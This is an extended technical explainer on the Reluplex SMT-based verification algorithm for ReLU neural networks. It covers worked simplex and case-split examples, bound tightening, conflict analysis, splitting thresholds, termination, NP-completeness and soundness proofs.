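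The run starts like the satisfiable one. An update raises x₄ to 1.5. Simplex then pivots a₃ with x₂ᶠ and raises x₂ᶠ to 1.5, and Update_b copies that value to x₂ᵇ. Next, simplex pivots a₁ with the input x₁ and returns a₁ to 0, which sets x₁ to 1.5 as well.

This time the input is too large, because its upper bound is 1. In its row, x₁ = x₂ᵇ − a₁, only x₂ᵇ offers slack, since a₁ would have to rise above 0 to bring x₁ down. Simplex pivots x₁ with x₂ᵇ and lowers both to 1. It then pivots a₂ with x₃ᵇ, and returning a₂ to 0 lowers x₃ᵇ to −1. The tableau is now

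```
x₂ᵇ =  x₁ + a₁
x₃ᵇ = −x₁ + a₂
x₂ᶠ =  x₄ − x₃ᶠ − a₃
```

All bounds hold, but neuron 2 has the values (1, 1.5) and should output 1. Both of its variables are basic, so the solver must apply PivotForRelu before it can change either. Suppose it pivots x₂ᶠ with x₃ᶠ and applies Update_f. This lowers x₂ᶠ to 1 and raises x₃ᶠ to 0.5 to keep the output at 1.5. Neuron 3 now has the values (−1, 0.5) but should output 0. The solver pivots x₃ᶠ with x₂ᶠ and lowers x₃ᶠ to 0, which raises x₂ᶠ back to 1.5.

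The table lists the values after each update. Bold marks a variable outside its bounds and italics mark an inconsistent pair.

| | x₁ | x₂ᵇ | x₂ᶠ | x₃ᵇ | x₃ᶠ | x₄ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bounds | −1 to 1 | none | at least 0 | none | at least 0 | 1.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ raised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | **1.5** |
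| a₃ returned to 0 | 0 | *0* | *1.5* | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ᵇ repaired | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ returned to 0 | **1.5** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | **1.5** | 0 |
| x₁ returned to 1 | 1 | *1* | *1.5* | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| a₂ returned to 0 | 1 | *1* | *1.5* | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ᶠ repaired | 1 | 1 | 1 | *−1* | *0.5* | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
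| x₃ᶠ repaired | 1 | *1* | *1.5* | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row equals the row two above it, and the tableau is the same too. A solver that keeps making the same choices will repeat these two pivots and two updates forever. Every bound holds throughout the cycle, so simplex has no violated bounds to correct.

Other repairs also fail. If the solver raises x₂ᵇ to 1.5 instead of lowering x₂ᶠ, the input also rises to 1.5, and simplex brings both back to 1. If it repairs neuron 3 by raising x₃ᵇ to 0.5, the input and x₂ᵇ both move to −0.5, which leaves neuron 2 at (−0.5, 1).

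Since the linear part has a solution and the query has none, only a case split or tighter bounds can end the run.

### The split rule

The rule ReluSplit replaces the current problem with two subproblems. In the journal version of 2021, it makes these changes:

| Case | Bounds | New equation |
|---|---|---|
| active | xᵇ ≥ 0 | xᶠ = xᵇ |
| inactive | xᵇ ≤ 0 and xᶠ = 0 | none |

The 2017 rule changed only the bounds of xᵇ. If a variable already has a tighter bound than the rule would set, it keeps that bound. In both subproblems the linear constraints now enforce the ReLU, so this neuron needs no more repairs. The two cases overlap at xᵇ = 0, which is harmless. Together they cover every possible value of xᵇ, so each solution of the original query is also a solution of at least one subproblem.

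The active case needs an equation because bounds alone cannot force two variables to be equal. The solver adds it with a new variable, in the same way as the equations of the network. For neuron 2 this is a₄ = x₂ᶠ − x₂ᵇ, with both bounds of a₄ set to 0. A tableau row may contain only non-basic variables on the right, so the solver replaces any basic variable there by its own row. If the split comes when neuron 2 has the values (1, 1.5), and the tableau is the one shown above, the new row is

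```
a₄ = x₄ − x₃ᶠ − x₁ − a₁ − a₃
```

The new variable starts at the value this row gives it, here 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the assignment still satisfies all the equations. The ReLU's inconsistency is now an ordinary bound violation, which simplex can handle.

Simplex has to lower a₄ to 0. The output x₄ is already at its lower bound and x₁ at its upper bound, so only x₃ᶠ can move in the right direction. The pivot gives

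```
x₃ᶠ = x₄ − x₁ − a₁ − a₃ − a₄
x₂ᶠ = x₁ + a₁ + a₄
```

and the update raises x₃ᶠ to 0.5 and lowers x₂ᶠ to 1. The solver has been here before, as these are the values in the second-to-last row of the table. But it can no longer go back to (1, 1.5), because the new equation ties x₂ᶠ to x₂ᵇ.

### The tree of subproblems

Neuron 3 is still inconsistent, with the values (−1, 0.5), and repair cannot fix it. Lowering x₃ᶠ to 0 would reduce the output to 1, and simplex would have to raise x₃ᶠ again. Raising x₃ᵇ to 0.5 would move x₁ and x₂ᵇ to −0.5, but x₂ᵇ must be at least 0 in the active case of neuron 2. After enough failed attempts, the solver splits neuron 3 as well.

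If neuron 3 is inactive, x₃ᶠ must be 0. It cannot reach 0 because, in its row, x₄ is at its lower bound, x₁ is at its upper bound, and the other variables must stay at 0. The Failure rule applies, and this subproblem is UNSAT. If neuron 3 is active, the equations give x₂ᶠ = x₁ and x₃ᶠ = −x₁, so the output is 0 for every input and this subproblem is also UNSAT.

The solver now backtracks. It has refuted everything that follows from neuron 2 being active, so it removes the constraints of that case and turns to the inactive one. There x₂ᶠ is 0 and neuron 3 has to produce the whole output of at least 1.5. Simplex finds nothing wrong with this, because no equation connects x₃ᶠ to x₃ᵇ. Repair fails again, and the solver splits neuron 3 a second time, in a different subproblem from before. The complete search tree is

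```
query
├─ neuron 2 active
│  ├─ neuron 3 active      x₄ = 0           UNSAT
│  └─ neuron 3 inactive    x₄ = x₁ ≤ 1      UNSAT
└─ neuron 2 inactive
   ├─ neuron 3 active      x₄ = −x₁ ≤ 1     UNSAT
   └─ neuron 3 inactive    x₄ = 0           UNSAT
```

The tree has three splits and four leaves. Every leaf is UNSAT, so the query is too, which means the network never outputs a value between 1.5 and 2 on this input range.

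In this example, delaying the splits saves no work. A solver that splits every ReLU at the start gets the same four linear problems without the failed repairs.

Trees are often less regular, because a branch ends as soon as its linear part has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give an example with two inputs, p and q, and two hidden neurons, g and h, one after the other:

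```
gᵇ = p − q          2 ≤ p ≤ 3
hᵇ = −2gᶠ          −1 ≤ q ≤ 1
y  = hᶠ          0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5
```

(They also limit gᵇ to at most 0.5. That already makes the linear part unsolvable, since p − q is at least 1, but their tree does not need this bound.) The solver splits g first:

```
query
├─ g inactive          gᵇ ≤ 0, but gᵇ ≥ 1              UNSAT
└─ g active
   ├─ h inactive       hᶠ = 0, but hᶠ ≥ 0.25           UNSAT
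   └─ h active         hᵇ ≥ 0, but hᵇ = −2gᶠ ≤ −2      UNSAT
```

The first branch fails before the solver has to split h, so the tree has two splits and three leaves. The order of the splits also affects the size of the tree. If the solver splits h first, both cases fail immediately. An inactive h outputs 0, which is too small, and an active h would output −2gᶠ, which cannot be positive. That tree has one split and two leaves, because the solver never has to split g.

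*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) classifies this search as branch and bound, a general method that divides a problem into parts and discards a part when a simpler, looser version of it has no acceptable solution. In Reluplex, the looser version is the linear part. The solver first tries to refute the linear part with simplex and to find a counterexample through repair, both of which take less computation than branching. It branches only if both attempts fail.

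### How tighter bounds replace splits

A tableau row can restrict a variable more than its stated bounds do. If x₂ᵇ = x₁ + a₁, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and a₁ fixed at 0, then x₂ᵇ also lies between −1 and 1. Katz and colleagues turn this into two rules, deriveLowerBound and deriveUpperBound, which apply to any basic variable xᵢ:

```
l(xᵢ) := Σ₊ Tᵢⱼ · l(xⱼ) + Σ₋ Tᵢⱼ · u(xⱼ)      if this is higher than the old l(xᵢ)
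u(xᵢ) := Σ₊ Tᵢⱼ · u(xⱼ) + Σ₋ Tᵢⱼ · l(xⱼ)      if this is lower than the old u(xᵢ)
```

Here Σ₊ runs over the non-basic variables with a positive coefficient in the row of xᵢ, and Σ₋ over those with a negative one. The row gives its smallest value when the variables with positive coefficients are at their lower bounds and those with negative coefficients are at their upper bounds. The new bounds do not depend on the current assignment, so they hold for every solution of the subproblem, and they can lead to further bounds in other rows.

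A narrower range can determine the phase of a ReLU, that is, whether it is active or inactive. Katz and colleagues use three conditions:

- If the lower bound of xᵇ is above 0, the ReLU is active.
- If the lower bound of xᶠ is above 0, the ReLU is active.
- If the upper bound of xᵇ is below 0, the ReLU is inactive.

The solver then adds the constraints of that phase, as a split would, but has only one case to examine. For xᵇ, a bound of exactly 0 is also enough, since both phases output 0 when xᵇ is 0. For xᶠ, the bound must be strictly positive, because every ReLU output starts with a lower bound of 0.

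These rules settle the query with p and q without any split. The first row gives gᵇ ≥ 1, so g is active and gᶠ = gᵇ ≥ 1. The required output gives hᶠ ≥ 0.25, so h is active too and hᵇ = hᶠ ≥ 0.25. But the row hᵇ = −2gᶠ gives hᵇ ≤ −2, and no value of hᵇ can satisfy both bounds. The journal version has a separate rule, Failure₂, that returns UNSAT as soon as a variable has contradictory bounds.

The query on the small network needs one split. Before it, the rows give only

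```
−1 ≤ x₂ᵇ ≤ 1      0 ≤ x₂ᶠ ≤ 2
−1 ≤ x₃ᵇ ≤ 1      0 ≤ x₃ᶠ ≤ 2
```

and neither phase follows from these ranges. The solver splits neuron 2 and tightens the bounds again in each case.

If neuron 2 is active, x₂ᶠ equals x₂ᵇ and is at most 1. The output must be at least 1.5, so the row x₃ᶠ = x₄ − x₂ᶠ − a₃ gives x₃ᶠ ≥ 0.5. Neuron 3 must then be active too, so x₃ᶠ equals x₃ᵇ. But x₂ᵇ ≥ 0 means x₁ ≥ 0, so x₃ᵇ = −x₁ + a₂ is at most 0, which contradicts x₃ᶠ ≥ 0.5.

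If neuron 2 is inactive, the same row gives x₃ᶠ ≥ 1.5. Neuron 3 is active again and x₃ᶠ equals x₃ᵇ, which is at most 1. This is another contradiction, so the tree ends with one split and two leaves instead of three splits and four leaves. (The rules tighten only basic variables, so some of these steps need a pivot first.)

Even that one split is avoidable. The formulas use only the rows of the tableau, and no row records that the output of a ReLU cannot exceed the largest positive value its input can take. Isac and colleagues list rules that carry bounds across the ReLU itself:

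| Known bound | New bound |
|---|---|
| l(xᶠ) is positive | l(xᵇ) := l(xᶠ) |
| l(xᵇ) is positive | l(xᶠ) := l(xᵇ) |
| any u(xᶠ) | u(xᵇ) := u(xᶠ) |
| u(xᵇ) is zero or negative | u(xᶠ) := 0 |
| u(xᵇ) is positive | u(xᶠ) := u(xᵇ) |

With these rules, the inputs of both hidden neurons are at most 1, so their outputs are also at most 1. The two outputs must add up to at least 1.5, so each is at least 0.5. By the first rule in the table, the inputs have the same lower bound, so x₂ᵇ ≥ 0.5 and x₃ᵇ ≥ 0.5. The first of these requires x₁ ≥ 0.5 and the second requires x₁ ≤ −0.5, so the query is UNSAT before any split.

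Later solvers use such rules routinely. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example with an equation like that of neuron h, b₂ = −2f₁. Because f₁ cannot be negative, b₂ is at most 0, and the solver derives without a case split that the neuron's output f₂ is also at most 0.

Tightening cannot replace simplex, because each application uses only one row. In the unsolvable example with s₁ = x + y, s₂ = −x − 2y and s₃ = −x + y, x and y have no bounds, so the original rows give no finite range for any variable. The row s₃ = −3s₁ − 2s₂ appears only after two pivots. It gives s₃ an upper bound of −4, which contradicts s₃ ≥ 1. Isac and colleagues prove that every UNSAT answer from simplex amounts to such a contradiction. When a variable is too small and its row offers no slack, the tightening formula applied to that row gives an upper bound below the variable's lower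 bound.

Tightening also takes time, and ordinary simplex solvers use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues consider it worth the time in Reluplex because it can eliminate ReLUs. They tighten the bounds of each newly basic variable, and once every few thousand pivots they go through all the rows to tighten more bounds. On the ACAS Xu networks, they often found that after splits on about 10% of the 300 ReLUs, tightening had fixed all the others. A full tree over 30 ReLUs is far smaller than one over all 300, but it would still have about a billion leaves, so the search stays manageable only if many branches end early.

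A related shortcut, which Katz and colleagues call under-approximation, skips part of the search space. If xᵇ ranges from −0.001 to 5, for example, the ReLU is active on nearly all of that range, so the solver can raise the lower bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Similarly, if the upper bound of xᶠ is tiny, the solver can set it to 0 and treat the ReLU as inactive. Any counterexample found this way is genuine, because it also satisfies the original constraints, but an UNSAT answer doesn't prove that the original query is unsatisfiable, since a counterexample may lie in the part the solver skipped.

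### Undoing several splits at once

When a subproblem has contradictory bounds, the solver can undo the latest split and try its other case. If there are no splits left to undo, the query is UNSAT. But the latest split may not have caused the contradiction.

Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that finds contradictory bounds for a variable after eight nested splits. If the contradiction follows directly from the fifth split but wasn't detected earlier, the last three splits are irrelevant, and the solver can undo them all and move to the other case of the fifth. If it undid one split at a time, it could first have to try seven more combinations of the sixth, seventh and eighth splits, all of which lead to the same contradiction.

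To do this, the solver has to know which splits each bound depends on. A bound from the original query depends on none, a bound set by a split depends on that split, and a derived bound depends on all the splits behind the bounds used to derive it. SAT and SMT solvers have long used this technique, called conflict analysis, and Katz and colleagues built it into their implementation.

How much the solver can undo depends on which contradiction it finds. In the earlier query with p and q, the solver might split g, try the active case first, and then split h. If h is inactive, hᶠ = 0, which contradicts hᶠ ≥ 0.25. If h is active, hᶠ = −2gᶠ ≤ 0, which contradicts the same bound. Neither contradiction uses the assumption that g is active, so the solver can undo the split on g too and answer UNSAT without trying the case where g is inactive.

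Isac and colleagues refute the last leaf of their tree differently, using the bound hᵇ ≤ −2. This bound follows from gᶠ ≥ 1, which holds in that leaf because the split made gᶠ equal to gᵇ. A solver that traces this contradiction back will find that it depends on the split on g, so the solver must still examine the other case.

More recent work tries to find smaller sets of responsible splits. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver built on Marabou, an open-source verifier that includes the Reluplex algorithm. The solver traces each contradiction back through the derived bounds, drops those not needed to derive it, and records the remaining combination of splits so that the search can avoid it later. This is called clause learning. On four sets of benchmarks, the solver was 2.3 to 5 times as fast on average for unsatisfiable queries as a version of Marabou that writes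 proofs in the same format. For satisfiable queries, its speed ranged from 0.66 to 2.9 times that of the same version. This conflict analysis may not account for all of the gain, because PICID also changes how the solver chooses the next ReLU to split.

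## The splitting threshold and termination

A solver that only repairs ReLUs may never stop, while one that splits all n ReLUs at the start can face 2ⁿ linear problems. Reluplex keeps a counter for each ReLU pair to decide when to split it. In Katz and colleagues' solver, the counter increases by 1 whenever Update_b, Update_f or PivotForRelu is applied to that pair, and the solver splits the ReLU when the counter reaches 5. Ordinary simplex steps do not increase the counter, even if they undo a repair.

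### The counter in the cycling run

The query that asks the small network for an output between 1.5 and 2 has no solution, and the solver moved a surplus of 0.5 back and forth between neurons 2 and 3. The table shows both counters during that run, with each pair written as (xᵇ, xᶠ).

| Step | Neuron 2 | Counter of 2 | Neuron 3 | Counter of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update_b raises x₂ᵇ | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
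| simplex restores the bounds | (1, 1.5) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| PivotForRelu on x₂ᶠ | (1, 1.5) | 2 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Update_f lowers x₂ᶠ | (1, 1) | 3 | (−1, 0.5) | 0 |
| PivotForRelu on x₃ᶠ | (1, 1) | 3 | (−1, 0.5) | 1 |
| Update_f lowers x₃ᶠ | (1, 1.5) | 3 | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| PivotForRelu on x₂ᶠ | (1, 1.5) | 4 | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| Update_f lowers x₂ᶠ | (1, 1) | 5 | (−1, 0.5) | 2 |

Neuron 2 reaches the threshold of 5 the third time a repair changes its values, because two pivots also count toward it. The number of repair attempts the threshold allows therefore depends on how many need a pivot. The solver gets five attempts if one variable of the pair is already non-basic each time, but only two complete ones if both are always basic.

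The main text of the 2017 paper mentions only the two updates when it introduces the threshold. Its appendix on termination and its account of the experiments also include PivotForRelu. Termination depends on including it, because PivotForRelu does not require the pair to be inconsistent, and the rules would otherwise let a solver swap x₂ᶠ and x₃ᶠ back and forth forever without changing any values.

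The paper is also inconsistent about when the solver splits. In one place it splits when the count "exceeds" the threshold, and in another when the count has "reached" it. If the solver splits neuron 2 as soon as its counter reaches 5, the pair has the consistent values (1, 1). If it waits until the pair next needs a repair, it repairs neuron 3 first, and neuron 2 is back at (1, 1.5). The difference is a step or two and does not affect the termination argument.

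### Why the search must end

Suppose the network has n ReLUs and the solver allows t repair steps per pair. Consider one branch of the search tree, from the original query down to a leaf. Katz and colleagues' argument combines three facts about it:

1. Every run of simplex is finite if the solver follows an anti-cycling strategy such as Bland's rule. It ends either with all variables within their bounds or with the answer UNSAT.
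2. No pair can receive more than t repair steps, because the solver then splits it.
3. A pair that the solver has split needs no more repair, because the linear constraints now enforce its ReLU. The solver therefore splits each pair at most once on a branch.

A branch thus contains at most n·t repair steps and n splits. Simplex runs once at the start and at most once after each repair or split, so it runs at most n·t + n + 1 times per branch. Once the solver has split all n pairs, any solution of the linear part also satisfies every ReLU, and the next simplex run decides that subproblem. The tree has at most 2ⁿ leaves, so the search is finite.

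For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs and a threshold of 5, the limit is 1,500 repair steps per branch. This assumes that a split leaves the other pairs' counters unchanged, which Katz and colleagues do not specify. If every split reset the counters to zero, n pairs could each be repaired t times before the first split, n − 1 pairs before the second, and so on. The limit would then be t·n(n + 1)/2, which is still finite but comes to 225,750 steps for the same network.

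The termination argument assumes exact arithmetic, which the implementation by Katz and colleagues does not use. It also assumes that a split makes the ReLU pair linear, but the ReluSplit rule in the 2017 paper does not do this, because it sets a bound on xᵇ without adding an equation. The rule applies only while xᵇ can still be either negative or positive.

Under the 2017 rule, the cycling run can continue even after the solver splits both neurons. Suppose it makes neuron 2 active, with x₂ᵇ ≥ 0, and neuron 3 inactive, with x₃ᵇ ≤ 0. During the cycle x₂ᵇ is 1 and x₃ᵇ is −1, so both new bounds already hold and change nothing. The value of x₂ᶠ can keep alternating between 1.5 and 1, and that of x₃ᶠ between 0 and 0.5. The solver cannot split either neuron again, because neither xᵇ can now take both signs. Under the corrected 2021 rule, the same splits add x₂ᶠ = x₂ᵇ and set x₃ᶠ to 0. The output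 then equals the input, which is at most 1, and simplex returns UNSAT.

Bound tightening can also continue forever, a case the published argument omits. For example, suppose x = y/2 and y = x/2, with both variables between 0 and 1. The only solution is x = y = 0. The first equation gives x ≤ 1/2, the second then gives y ≤ 1/4, the first gives x ≤ 1/8, and the upper bounds keep shrinking without ever reaching 0. Bland's rule does not prevent this, because its termination guarantee assumes fixed bounds. A solver can avoid the problem by limiting the number of tightening rounds between splits.

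### Splitting early or late

With a threshold of zero, the solver splits violated ReLUs and never repairs them. It first runs simplex on the linear part, then splits a ReLU only if the resulting point violates it. It may therefore finish without splitting every ReLU, unlike a solver that splits them all in advance.

The satisfiable query on the small network, with the output between 0.5 and 1, can also be solved by splitting. Simplex leaves neuron 2 at (0, 0.5), and the solver splits it instead of repairing it. In the active case, the new equation makes the two values of neuron 2 equal, as the repair did. If simplex follows Bland's rule, it raises x₂ᵇ and x₁ to 0.5, lowers x₃ᵇ to −0.5 and finds the same counterexample. This takes four pivots and one split, whereas the original run took three pivots and one repair.

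That comparison assumes that the solver tries the active case first. If it starts with the inactive case, neuron 3 has to produce the output of 0.5, which it cannot do for any permitted input. Without bound tightening, the solver needs another split to detect this, and it must refute both resulting subproblems before trying the active case. Choosing the wrong case first can therefore force the solver to refute an entire subtree, whereas a wrong repair usually adds only a few pivots.

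On the unsolvable query, the repairs add work without shrinking the search tree, which has three splits and four leaves at any threshold as long as the solver does not tighten any bounds. With a threshold of 5, the solver performs seven repair steps before its first split, five on neuron 2 and two on neuron 3. With a threshold of 20, it would perform 38, nearly all of them repeating the same cycle. Each step changes the tableau or the values, and on a large network each pivot requires recalculating a large table of coefficients.

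Some of this waste can be worth accepting, because repair adds at most n·t steps to a branch, while avoiding a single split can halve the tree below that point. Katz and colleagues expect a moderate threshold to confine splits to the "problematic" pairs. This works if many violated ReLUs are easy to repair, but a low threshold is better if most need a split anyway.

### Choosing which ReLU to split

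The solver also uses the counter to choose which ReLU to split, starting with the first pair to reach the threshold. Repeated failure to repair a ReLU can indicate that it conflicts with the rest of the query.

In the earlier query with inputs p and q, for example, splitting neuron h before neuron g gives the smaller tree. The query's equations are gᵇ = p − q, hᵇ = −2gᶠ and y = hᶠ, with p ≥ 2 and y ≥ 0.25.

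Suppose simplex has found p = 2, gᵇ = 2 and y = hᶠ = 0.25, with every other variable at zero. Both neurons violate their ReLU constraints, since (gᵇ, gᶠ) = (2, 0) and (hᵇ, hᶠ) = (0, 0.25). The solver repairs g by raising gᶠ to 2, and simplex lowers hᵇ to −4 to restore the second equation. Neuron g now satisfies its constraint, and its counter is 1.

Neuron h has the values (−4, 0.25) and should output 0. The solver pivots hᶠ with y and lowers hᶠ to 0, but y falls with it, and simplex has to raise both to 0.25 again. Each round adds 2 to h's counter and leaves g's unchanged. In the third round, h's counter reaches 5 and the solver splits h, which gives the smaller tree.

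This outcome depends on what simplex does after the repair of g. Simplex could also have restored the second equation by lowering gᶠ back to 0. That would have undone the repair, and g's counter would have risen too. A high count may therefore reflect an unlucky series of pivots rather than a real conflict.

The counter also ignores the size of a violation. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, measure it instead. They define the error of a ReLU pair as

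```
min(xᶠ − xᵇ, xᶠ)
```

The first term is the error if the ReLU is meant to be active, and the second is the error if it is meant to be inactive. Their solver restricts each pair to values with xᶠ ≥ xᵇ and xᶠ ≥ 0, so the error is never negative. It is zero exactly when the pair is consistent. The solver tries to reduce the sum of these errors, and when it must split, it picks the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on that sum.

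In the cycling run, neuron 2 has an error of 0.5 at (1, 1.5) and none at (1, 1). Neuron 3 has an error of 0.5 at (−1, 0.5) and none at (−1, 0). The sum of the errors stays at 0.5 throughout the cycle, which immediately shows that the repairs make no progress. The solver, however, reacts only when the counters reach the threshold.

### The thresholds in use

Both versions of the Reluplex paper give a splitting threshold of 5. Katz and colleagues say they found by experiment that this value works well, but they publish no results for other values.

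The 2020 paper on parallelization by Wu and colleagues attributes a different threshold, 20, to the original Reluplex paper and adds that splitting even earlier helps in some cases. The attribution seems to be a mistake. The Python documentation of Marabou, the solver Wu and colleagues used for their experiments, lists 20 as the default and has a copyright notice for 2017–2019. The two numbers may also measure different things. Wu and colleagues define the threshold as the number of times the solver repairs a ReLU and do not mention pivots. If a repair with a pivot counts once, 20 repairs could be as many as 40 steps in Katz and colleagues' count.

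The evidence for earlier splitting is thin. Wu and colleagues lowered the threshold from 20 to 1 for networks with at most 10 inputs. This affected the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but not their image networks, which have between 128 and 2,048. They chose the settings with a grid search on a small subset of their benchmarks and do not report how the individual values performed. They also switched on a stronger form of bound tightening for the same small-input networks. With stronger tightening, one split can fix more of the other ReLUs, so the best threshold may well depend on the tightening used. The published results therefore do not show how much the lower threshold contributed.

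The choice of splitting threshold no longer matters much in current versions of Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method based on the sum of errors has replaced Reluplex's repair procedure as the default. The new method also has to give up and split at some point, but it does so when it has used up a fixed computation budget for the whole search, not for a single ReLU.

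Recent tuning work concentrates on what to split. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska (2026), in *Cubing for Tuning*, adjust Marabou separately for each query by trying out settings on small parts of that query. They vary the rule for choosing which neuron to split and how often the solver splits a neuron instead of dividing the range of an input, but they do not tune the repair threshold. On 259 queries about a robot navigation system, their method found a better setting for 53 and cut the total running time of those by 44%. With all 53 new settings, the solver divided inputs less often, and with 45 of them it never did.

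### The worst case

The worst case is exponential for any threshold, because the tree can still have 2ⁿ leaves. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a solution is easy to check and that a fast method for solving this problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Katz and colleagues' proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into network verification. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The rest of the translation is

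```
not x               1 − x
q₁ or q₂ or q₃      y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)
all m clauses       y₁ + … + yₘ = m
```

If at least one of the three terms in a clause is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. Each clause needs only one ReLU, and the query is whether the outputs of all m clauses can add up to m.

The difficulty is that a network input can take any value between 0 and 1. If every input is 1/2, every term is 1/2 as well, whether negated or not. The three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so each clause outputs 1 and the query is satisfiable even if the formula is not. The construction therefore needs an extra part that forces each input to be close to 0 or 1. For a small number ε, the 2017 paper uses

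```
max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)
```

and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε.

This does not work, as Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out. For x = 2ε, both terms are 0, so the result is within the permitted range although x is not close enough to 0. They add that for any ε up to 1/2, every x between 0 and 1 passes the test, which includes the troublesome 1/2. Their replacement is

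```
max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2
```

with a required result of 0. The two ReLUs together compute the distance between x and 1/2, in the same way as the small network computes an absolute value. That distance is 1/2 only if x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues corrected the same error in their 2021 version by a different route.

The other half of the proof, that a solution is easy to check, has a gap that remains in the 2021 version. Katz and colleagues propose guessing an input and running the network on it. But an input is a real number, and they do not show that whenever solutions exist, at least one has a reasonably short representation. Without a limit on its length, writing down the guess could take too long.

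Sälzer and Lange avoid this by guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive. The guess takes one bit per ReLU and leaves a linear problem, which can be solved in polynomial time, though not with simplex. Each guess corresponds to one leaf of the full search tree, so the hard part is finding the right leaf. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), the longer version of their article, also closes the original gap. If a linear problem with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of limited length, so the length of the network's input can be limited too. Sälzer and Lange consider the result itself to be beyond doubt.

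Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the number of guesses is also bounded, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs and linear neurons the network has. The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

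NP-completeness alone does not prove that verification requires exponential time. A faster method for 3-SAT would not by itself give a faster verifier, because the verifier would first have to translate the network into a 3-SAT formula, which could be large enough to cancel the speedup.

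## Why the answers are correct

The splitting threshold ensures that the search ends, but not that its answer is correct. In an appendix, both versions of the Reluplex paper offer proofs that every answer the rules produce is correct and that the rules can reach an answer on every query. With exact arithmetic, the 2021 journal version establishes both claims. The 2017 version establishes only the first. Its rules cannot answer every query because its way of splitting a ReLU leaves out a constraint.

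### Witnesses and refutations

The proof treats a run of the solver as a derivation tree. Each node is a solver state, made up of the basic variables, tableau, bounds, variable values and ReLU pairs. Applying a rule to a node produces its children. Most rules produce one child, ReluSplit produces two, and a rule that gives an answer produces a leaf marked SAT or UNSAT.

The search trees in the earlier sections show only the splits, while a derivation tree also has a node for every pivot, update and tightened bound. For the satisfiable run on the small network, the derivation tree is a chain of ten nodes: the initial state, one state after each of the three pivots and five updates, and the SAT leaf.

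A derivation is a sequence of such trees. It starts with the initial state alone, and each later tree extends the previous one by applying one rule to one leaf. Four definitions build on this:

- A witness is a derivation whose last tree has at least one SAT leaf.
- A refutation is a derivation whose last tree has only UNSAT leaves.
- The rules are sound if every query with a witness has a solution and every query with a refutation has none.
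- The rules are complete if every query has a witness or a refutation.

Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, because a set of rules that never gave an answer would be sound, and a single rule that always answered SAT would be complete.

Completeness is also weaker than termination. It requires only that some derivation reaches an answer for every query, while termination requires that the solver's own choices lead to one. In the cycling run, the solver follows the rules but alternates forever between repairing neurons 2 and 3, although the same query has a refutation with three splits. A strategy that always reaches an answer does imply completeness, because it produces a witness or a refutation for every query.

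### What each rule can change

The proof checks what each rule does to the state. The effects below are from the journal version.

| Rule | Values | Tableau | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot₁, Pivot₂, PivotForRelu | unchanged | new form, same solutions | unchanged |
| Update, Update_b, Update_f | changed | unchanged | unchanged |
| deriveLowerBound, deriveUpperBound | unchanged | unchanged | tighter |
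| ReluSplit, inactive case | unchanged | unchanged | tighter |
| ReluSplit, active case | one new variable gets a value | one more equation | tighter |

No rule changes R, the list of ReLU pairs. The remaining rules (ReluSuccess, Failure₁ and Failure₂) only return answers. Failure₁ is the journal version's name for the simplex rule Failure.

Three lemmas follow from these effects. By Lemma 1, the current values always satisfy the equations of the current tableau, and any assignment that satisfies the current tableau also satisfies the original one.

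The first part holds for the same reasons as in simplex, and a split preserves it because the new variable starts at the value its row gives it. The second part holds because an extra equation can remove solutions but cannot create any.

By Lemma 3, no lower bound is below its starting value, no upper bound is above its starting value, and R is still the original list of ReLU pairs.

### SAT answers

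ReluSuccess answers SAT when all variables are within their bounds and all ReLU pairs are consistent. By then the solver may have split many ReLUs and tightened many bounds, so it is checking the values against a different set of constraints from the original query. Lemmas 1 and 3 close this distance:

- The values satisfy the current tableau, so they satisfy the original equations.
- They are within the current bounds, so they are within the original, wider ones.
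- They are consistent for every pair in R, and R has not changed.

The values therefore solve the original query. Anyone can also check a SAT answer by running the network on the input the solver returns. An UNSAT answer comes with no such input, so confidence in it depends more on the proof.

### UNSAT answers

Suppose the query has a solution σ, which need not match the solver's current values. It satisfies the original equations and bounds and every ReLU constraint. Lemma 2 states that every tree in every derivation then has either a SAT leaf or an unfinished leaf whose equations and bounds σ satisfies. In both cases, at least one leaf is not UNSAT, so the derivation is not a refutation. Therefore, a query with a refutation has no solution.

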